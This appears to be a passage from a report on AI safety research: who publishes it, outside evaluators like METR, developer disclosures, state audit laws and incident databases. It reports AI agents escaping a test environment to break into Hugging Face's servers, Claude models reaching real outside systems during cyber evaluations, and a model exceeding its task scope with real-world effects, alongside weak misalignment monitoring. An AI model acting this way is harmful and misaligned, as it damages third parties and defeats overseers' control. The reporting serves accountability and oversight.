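Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a much larger and less selective collection. They filtered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences by keyword and then with a language model, which left 6,442 papers on safety or ethics by 20,690 authors. Among people with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations are within one of the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers.

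That last figure has little to do with the divide between the fields, because a few very well-connected people would link almost any two groups in this network. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the same 1% still lay on 53% of the paths. The divide shows up, less dramatically, in how many researchers can reach each other across the two fields. Within five steps, 17% of safety-ethics pairs can do so, against 21.5% with shuffled labels. About half of authors with two or more papers also have work that draws on the vocabulary of both fields.

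Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers and found that 95.4% of those they could read in full did not engage with the tensions between AI safety and AI ethics. Only 32 papers were written to discredit the other field, and 59 to build common ground. The 95.4% is hard to interpret without a comparison, since most papers in any specialty don't discuss neighboring ones. The safety papers in the collection also come partly from 35 prominent labs and individual researchers, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the field's research those labs produce.

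Research on AI bias is a useful comparison because it has a published Gini coefficient. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 papers for *Whose fairness?* and found a coefficient of 0.59 across 703 institutions. The coefficient falls to 0.39 across 369 institutions when only first authors are counted, which they take as a sign that leadership is more widely spread than participation.

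The lower figure, 0.39, is less reassuring than it seems because it is close to the maximum possible for this data. The 692 first authors come from 369 institutions, each with at least one, so the coefficient could reach only about 0.47 even if a single institution had all the rest. No similar coefficient seems to exist for safety papers, but bias research is clearly more concentrated by country than the papers in ETO's count. American first authors led 49% of the bias papers, although Shrestha and colleagues warn that their databases favour English-language work from rich countries.

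### How many papers each author writes

Lotka's law, under which most authors write only one paper, has a simple formula. In it, f(n) is the number of authors with exactly n papers:

$$f(n) = \frac{f(1)}{n^2}$$

If 1,000 people have one paper each, Lotka's law predicts that about 250 have two, 111 have three and 10 have ten. If nobody has more than 100 papers, 61% of authors have a single paper and about 6% have ten or more. That 6% hold about 45% of author credits, counting one credit for each author on each paper. A field that follows the law will look concentrated even if nobody keeps newcomers out.

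Roytburg and Miller provide the only available data on papers per author. Of the 20,690 authors in their data, 4,564 have two or more papers. The other 78% have just one, compared with the 61% that Lotka's law predicts.

Raising the formula's exponent from 2 to about 2.7 would reproduce the 78%. With the same cap of 100 papers, only about 1% of authors would have ten or more, and they would hold about 12% of the credits instead of 45%. This is a rough extrapolation, because one percentage isn't enough to tell whether the rest of the distribution follows the formula.

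Many one-time authors are also to be expected here because the data cover six years and twelve conferences, and many people had only just entered the field. Someone with one conference paper and ten preprints, for example, counts as a one-time author. A count over twenty years that included preprints would probably come closer to Lotka's figure.

The data mix safety with ethics, and separating them wouldn't help much. Roytburg and Miller count an author as purely safety only if all of that person's papers are about safety. The more papers people write, the more likely they are to end up in the mixed group, so the pure safety group would have too few prolific authors.

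### Why the counts disagree

The largest contributor's share depends strongly on which papers count. These figures use full counting:

| Papers counted | Number | Largest contributor | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, all safety articles, 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | Carnegie Mellon | 1.1% |
| ETO, most cited safety articles, 2019–2024 | about 5,500 | Tsinghua | 2.6% |
| Three conferences, 2019–2026 | about 2,300 | Google DeepMind | 4.7% |

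A broad definition of AI safety includes subjects that researchers study at thousands of universities, such as explaining a model's decisions or making a classifier robust. Most of these universities contribute a few papers each, and each paper reduces the leaders' share. The Gini coefficient could well rise at the same time, as it did when five small contributors joined the invented field described earlier.

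Lists of canonical papers select for influential work, which comes from a smaller number of organisations. The two ETO rows show this most clearly because they use the same definition of safety. The ten leading organisations account for at most 8% of all articles and at most 18% of the most cited ones. Some of that difference may come from joint papers, which count once for each organisation and may be more common among highly cited work.

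People who compile such lists also tend to start from what they already know. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected papers from the websites of 35 labs and researchers, and the 200-paper study began with landmark papers. A group unknown to everyone on the reading lists was unlikely to appear in either, so some of the concentration comes from the method. But the high citation counts of company papers suggest that the rest is real and that researchers rely heavily on the work of a few organisations, even though thousands of others publish.

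## Who tests the most capable models

Anyone with an account can test a commercially available model and write a paper about it. Testing an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards switched off, is much harder because only the developer can supply it. Few outside organisations get that kind of access, and the developer largely decides which ones do.

### One outside assessment, step by step

In November 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. If models help to build their successors, capabilities could advance faster than people can develop safeguards. The study is a useful example of outside evaluation because it describes the terms of the work as well as the results.

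Anthropic asked for the assessment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the company had started the process earlier in the year. According to his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and estimates of model progress, and interviewed researchers.

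Anthropic supplied the internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens (the units in which usage is measured), which it uses for evaluations and for its own research and engineering.

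METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of a public index of capabilities, so METR relied on the company for both the index and the data.

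Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much of the missing text falls under each.

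The missing evidence matters because METR did not fully accept Anthropic's assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That threshold is apparently a pace of progress twice what it was before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic said in August that it had not reached the threshold, though with less confidence than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR's estimate of 1.9 can't settle whether the threshold was crossed, because its confidence interval extends well above and below 2 and it covers a longer period than the one in dispute.

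### The organisations that do the testing

Developers almost certainly run far more tests on their own models than anyone else does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company began with roughly 141,000 transcripts when it looked for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 in which the UK AI Security Institute ran 43 tests. The first figure is more than 3,000 times the second, though it covers many evaluations rather than one.

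Several outside bodies test frontier models or review developers' tests:

- METR studies mainly the risk that people lose control of AI systems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it assessed the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.
- The UK AI Security Institute tests dangerous capabilities for the British government. It tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models.
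- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed, is its smaller American counterpart.
- Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models.
- Specialist organisations take on narrower work. SecureBio, a non-profit, reviews biological and chemical risks, and Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, is preparing to run evaluations and adversarial tests for Anthropic.

The earlier staff figures give a rough idea of how concentrated testing is. The British institute has about 100 technical staff, METR 31, the American centre about 30 and Apollo 19. The British institute employs 56% of these 180 people, and adding METR brings the share to 73%. These shares are approximate because the figures come from different years, many of the staff do other work, and the specialist organisations are not counted.

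Access to models is more concentrated than staff. In October 2026 Anthropic described three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those at the highest level have similar publication rights and roughly the same access as an employee.

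METR is so far the only evaluator with the highest level of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and the team with that access has six people. Counting how often system cards name each tester would miss differences in access, because a narrow review and months of work inside the company would each count as one mention.

Relying on a few testers also means one mistake can affect many tests. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

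### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Every few months Anthropic publishes a report on the risks from its models. In the 186-page August 2026 edition, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against the intentions of the people they work for) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

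Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR after reading the internal version of the section, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason will weaken as models become more capable. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

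Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion but could not check that evidence against the company's records. If Anthropic had overlooked an incident, for example, the reviewers probably could not have found it.

METR's other recent work at Anthropic had quite different terms:

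| Work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, published in October | Internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| Study of AI research speed, published in November | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |
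| Embedded team, announced in October | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No veto; can redact within narrow categories |

The legal terms alone don't reliably predict how much the public gets to read. Anthropic could have blocked the misalignment review but left it intact, apart from minor changes METR made in response to its comments. It heavily redacted the later study, presumably because METR had seen much more that competitors would like to know. An evaluator with more access is better informed, but the evidence it publishes isn't necessarily easier to check.

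The embedded team doesn't have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. It generally tries to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. The team works separately from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

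### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, examine internal records of the attack. In late August the two organisations published a report that showed the attack's scale, although they described their investigation as "brief".

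About a month later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigators. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face case, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The researchers say that the company's reasons were pretexts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI fired him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

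Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI says that all three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with journalists, a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers'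 open letter, including continued work with outside evaluators.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not published its investigation, and METR declined to comment. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. Their belief is weak evidence about what the three researchers did.

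On either account, METR lost its main technical contact at OpenAI soon after an investigation that embarrassed the company. Outside investigators need insiders who know which records exist and can explain them. Insiders who are unsure what they may share will probably share less, even if the company had good reason to dismiss their colleagues. The three researchers said their former colleagues had already become more afraid to speak. It would be useful to know whether METR's later work at OpenAI becomes slower or less informative.

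Clearer rules could make outside testing less dependent on individual employees. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and that assessments disclose any limits on access. Anthropic says it encourages employees to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. A similar rule at OpenAI might have prevented some of the dispute over Korbak's conversations, though not the dispute over Wang's access to an inbox.

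### The independence objection

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

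The companies also choose their evaluators. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as its negotiations continued. Even without threats, an evaluator that expects to ask for access again has a reason to avoid offending the company, and it may soften its wording without noticing.

By refusing payment, METR removes one obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. But METR still needs access to models, and the free tokens support some of its other research. An organisation that took payment from a developer but could easily find other clients might be less dependent on that developer than an unpaid organisation with no alternatives.

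METR's published criticisms are better evidence of independence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's previous risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For instance, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

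In each of its reviews in May, October and November, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence or methods but agreed that the risk was low or very low. A sceptic could conclude that METR won't contradict the company on the most important question, but METR may also have agreed because the risk was low. Telling these explanations apart would require a case in which the risk was clearly high.

Preparing for an outside review can also reveal incidents that a developer missed. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that its first search for cybersecurity incidents had missed. These contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

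Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank can't choose its regulator or end the supervision. Anthropic published its terms a month after Gyges wrote, and they address part of the objection, since METR can now publish findings without the company's approval and publicly challenge redactions. But the terms are still a private agreement, and six people can examine only a small part of what happens at a company with thousands of employees.

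Government testers don't need a developer's goodwill to keep operating. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of its task in nine of the 43 test runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The report was awkward for the institute too, because it had deliberately given the model internet access, a practice it has since stopped. Its decision to publish is fairly good evidence that it can disclose bad news about both a developer and itself.

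Government testers depend on politicians instead. The British institute is growing, while its American counterpart has lost staff and has no permanent leader.

### Testing and audit duties in law

A legally required audit doesn't depend on a developer choosing to invite an auditor. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the first American state to require such audits when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Large developers must retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement doesn't begin until 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

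The Illinois law requires developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Auditors check only whether developers follow their own frameworks, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Developers also hire their own auditors, so the law only partly answers the independence objection. New York's legislature had approved a similar audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026).

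The Great American AI Act, which two members of Congress released as a discussion draft in June, would go further by requiring developers to use auditors licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would also give the centre $100 million a year. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate and recommend changes. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the draft did not force companies to follow the recommendations, although an aide to one of its sponsors said the final bill would.

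In June President Trump also signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models, with early government access to models that have advanced cyber capabilities. Later that month, however, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, partly so that the government could finish building its testing framework. Hashim writes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that this amounted to a licensing regime without defined standards for what makes a model safe to release.

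Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have since signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but unlike the Illinois law, the accord is not legally binding.

If Congress overrides state AI laws before 2028, it could displace the Illinois audit requirement before any developer has had to undergo an audit. The Great American AI Act would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Transformer doubted in June that it would pass, because many House Democrats opposed it and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical. But other proposals have also included overriding state law. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes how commentators were still debating a leaked draft from Anthropic in late October that would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules.

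## What developers publish about their own models

Most public information about a new AI model comes from the company that made it, and the amount varies widely. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, while more than half of the models on Hugging Face had no documentation page in 2022.

### System cards and risk reports

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate websites, covers a fairly typical range of topics. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the card reports tests of whether the agent follows OpenAI's usage policies, invents facts or treats people unfairly, and whether users can get around its safeguards. It also covers how much the agent could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and how much it can do on its own.

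A system card describes a model at its release. A risk report, such as Anthropic's from August 2026, covers a company's models together and argues for a conclusion about how dangerous they are. It also has to discuss the company, because the danger depends partly on how well staff monitor the models.

Several teams may contribute to a single system card. For example, biologists might run the weapons tests while security engineers attack the safeguards, and someone then has to combine the results into one document before the release date. No developer seems to have published what a system card costs or how many people work on one.

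Writing the documentation is probably a small part of the work. For *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 models, averaging 40 minutes and about 600 words each. At that speed, one person could write 200 pages of 400 words in about 90 hours. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes longer than writing a card, and for a frontier model most of the work presumably goes into designing and running the tests. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), one developer said that designing new evaluation frameworks was "incredibly time consuming". Large companies can afford such work much more easily than small ones.

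### Model cards on a sharing site

Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and the typical card there is very short. Liang and colleagues examined all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, with an average length of 191 words. The 100 cards belonging to the most downloaded models averaged 521 words and were much more likely to mention problems:

| Section of the card | Filled in, all cards | Filled in, top 100 |
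|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Even the 2% for environmental impact overstates how many people wrote about it, because model-building software appears to have filled in about 85% of those sections automatically. This suggests that developers will document more if it takes no effort.

The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, so someone who downloaded a model usually got at least some documentation. Popular models may attract more careful developers, but documentation also seems to attract some users. After the Hugging Face employee added the 42 cards, weekly downloads of those models rose moderately compared with 92 similar models that had little or no documentation. The comparison covered only three weeks on either side of the change, so it can't show whether the effect lasted.

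These figures are now four years old. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked a newer sample of 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, but more than 80% had nothing on interpretability. The sample is too small and too different from the earlier data to show that cards have improved, but developers still seem to favor technical details over safety information.

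### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information that a developer could disclose, including the sources of training data, the water used in training, tests for risks and the number of users. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers compiled the information for the other six with some help from an AI agent.

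The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years. Writer and AI21 Labs, which like IBM sell mainly to businesses, came next. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group with an average of 36. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14, and Mistral was also near the bottom. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest American companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one.

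The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this exaggerates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several items harder to satisfy and added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, whose scores average 21.5. Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. Five companies from the 2024 index also dropped out, which could have moved the average in either direction.

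Part of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell 29 points and Mistral's fell 37, while Amazon's fell only 2 under the same new rules. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

The index measures openness in general. Only ten of its 100 items are in the categories for a model's risks and the measures taken against them, although some others, such as policies for reporting security incidents, also concern safety. IBM's score of 95 therefore doesn't mean that it publishes more safety research than Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

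### Reporting on social impacts

The ranking is quite different when only harms to society count. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report got 0 for not covering a topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret them.

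The table compares developers' average scores on this scale with their position in the Transparency Index:

| Developer | Social impact reporting (0–3) | Transparency Index group |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | Middle |
| Meta | 1.18 | Middle |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | Middle |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | Middle |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | Middle |
| Mistral | 0.32 | Bottom |
| AI21 Labs | 0.29 | Top |

Anthropic scored low even though it publishes long system cards. Reuel and colleagues left out subjects such as biological weapons, which take up much of the effort at frontier developers, and Anthropic's reports had nothing on environmental impact or labour. The averages also cover several years of releases, so Meta still ranks second although the documentation for its latest model in the data mentions bias only vaguely, a topic Meta used to cover well.

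Across all topics, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Reuel and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed papers on each topic. A paper about bias will describe its bias tests in detail, while a developer's report gets a zero for every topic it leaves out. More importantly, outsiders can't replace developers on some topics. They can test a model for bias, but they can't find out who labelled its training data or how much electricity the company used.

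Environmental reporting fell from an average of 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. One interviewee at a company said that the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies report nothing about it. Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation.

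### AI agents

An agent is an AI system that can carry out tasks with little supervision, such as booking a flight or editing files. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight items of public safety information on each of 30 widely used agents, up to the end of 2025. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 items, or 56%. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information on one.

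Only four agents had their own system cards, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and Google, so the top-3 share for this kind of document is 100%. The developers of 25 of the agents had published no results from internal safety tests.

These figures make the smaller companies look somewhat worse than they are. Staufer and colleagues counted only information about the agent itself, but nearly all the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and businesses that use the agents can read those models' system cards. A card for the model alone still leaves out important risks, because a model may be much more dangerous with access to someone's email and bank account than when it only answers questions.

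### Chinese and open-weight developers

Chinese developers published relatively little in 2025. DeepSeek scored 32 on the Transparency Index and Alibaba 26. Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, only Z.ai's had a published safety framework, compared with 14 of the other 25. Two native Chinese speakers checked this result, but Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may follow safety practices they don't document publicly. Despite having a framework, Z.ai averaged only 0.29 for its reporting on social impacts.

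DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta release model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that others can download and run the model. This makes outside testing easier, but outsiders can't learn from the weights what data the company used or which tests it ran. The three companies averaged 30 on the Transparency Index. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights, averaged 81, so open release doesn't by itself explain the other three companies' low scores.

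### Are longer documents more informative?

Wan and colleagues found that developers report many evaluations but often leave out the details needed to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model can do well on a test just because it saw the answers in training, so even a long list of scores is hard to interpret without this information.

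The three comparisons mostly record whether information is available, so none of them fully answers the objection. Reuel and colleagues, for instance, give credit for describing a test in detail but don't judge whether the test was good.

Length is a better guide to quality among short documents. A 500-word model card on Hugging Face has room for the model's limitations, while many shorter cards describe only training. Page count is a poor guide among frontier developers, which all publish long documents. But a detailed report is much easier to criticise than a one-page statement that the risk is low, because it gives critics something to examine. METR found Anthropic's evidence on misalignment far from adequate, and could explain why because the company had set out its reasoning.

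A better measure would be how many of a document's main results an outsider could reproduce. Even this would sometimes be unfair to companies, since publishing the exact questions from a biological weapons test could help people who want to build such weapons.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All such developers must publish basic facts about each new model they release, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each model, summarise their risk assessments, the results and the involvement of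 outside evaluators. Developers can publish this information about each model in a system card.

The law leaves out many of the subjects in the comparisons above. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Bias and ordinary environmental harm don't meet that definition. Developers that use less computing power are exempt no matter how many people use their models, though a state agency must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the law's thresholds.

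Companies don't have to publish reports on models they use only internally. Large developers instead send summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

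How much detail the public gets will depend on how California applies SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out the law, lists the level of detail in the frameworks as one of the choices the state still has to make.

New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly the same publication duties, with the same thresholds, from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers will also have to register with the state's financial regulator and help pay to administer the law. The regulator can write further rules, which might eventually specify more closely what companies must disclose. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Illinois will require similar transparency reports from 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the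 Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The state laws also require companies to report serious incidents.

Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Much of the documentation goes to regulators and to businesses that build on a model. For the most capable models, signatories send a full safety report to the EU's AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only if that would help assess or reduce risks. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The code may not have caused this difference, since companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

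Companies that mislead the public can also be sued under older laws. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company had "misled and endangered the public", created a public nuisance and violated a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

There is little evidence yet on whether companies publish more because of the new laws. The data for all three comparisons end in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's long documents from 2026 aren't clear evidence either, because the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as California's legislature noted in the law. Any effect should be easiest to see at companies that published little before and now meet the thresholds. If xAI is one of them, comparing its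 documents from 2025 and 2026 would be a good first test.

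## Who records AI incidents

Developers write about a model mostly around the time they release it. Outsiders record most of what goes wrong later. The best-known public collection of these records, the AI Incident Database, depends heavily on one editor. In late 2018, Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, began the work that became the database, and he launched it publicly in November 2020. A small non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. In mid-November 2026, the newest record on the database's home page was Incident 1828.

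### From a court filing to a database record

On 9 April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. The opposing lawyers noticed that some of the motion's legal citations were wrong. Andrew Dietderich, a partner at the firm, apologised to the judge on 18 April and admitted that the errors included AI "hallucinations", according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). Reuters, The New York Times and The Guardian also covered the apology, and the AI Incident Database based *Incident 1558* on their three articles.

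Anyone can submit an article through a form with fields for its web address, title, author, date and full text. Submitters attach the article to an existing incident or leave that field blank if the event seems new. The page for Incident 1558 doesn't show who submitted the articles, but it lists Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, as editor.

Atherton and McGregor ask editors to check that there was a specific event, that it involved an identifiable AI system, that the system helped cause the harm, that someone was harmed or nearly harmed, and that the evidence is adequate. Harm was probably the least obvious of these in this case, since the firm admitted its mistakes and nobody was injured. The guide counts an invented citation as an incident once it reaches a court, because it then burdens the judge and the other parties. If a colleague had caught the error in a private draft,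 an editor would normally not have recorded it.

A similar rule applies to near misses. A voice-cloning scam counts if a bank employee stops the transfer at the last moment. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't count, because its safeguard worked as designed.

All three articles concerned the same motion, so they belong in one record. News of any later penalty would belong there too. Atherton dated the incident to 9 April, when the firm filed the motion, rather than to the date of the apology that drew news coverage.

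The developer tag contains only the general class "generative AI developers", because the guide forbids editors to guess a developer from a law firm's clients or a product's popularity. The parties tagged as harmed include the court and another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner. Boies Schiller also appears in Incident 1555, but there the allegation concerns AI-assisted errors in its own brief. The number of times a company appears in the database is therefore a poor measure of its conduct without checking its role in each incident.

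Researchers can further classify incidents by type of harm or technical cause, but most records lack these classifications. The page for Incident 1558, for example, shows none. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents, of which one classification scheme covered 214 and another 188.

Editors also appear to have created the Sullivan & Cromwell record at least two months after the motion. Its number is higher than that of Incident 1551, which concerns an event of 17 June, so if editors assign numbers in order, they created it after that date.

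### Cases that are harder to count

The court filing had a clear date and a known author. Paeth and colleagues describe four kinds of case that are harder to fit into a database.

Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm continued long after the accusations because many children went into foster care. The database treats the scandal as one incident, although each family's experience could arguably count as its own.

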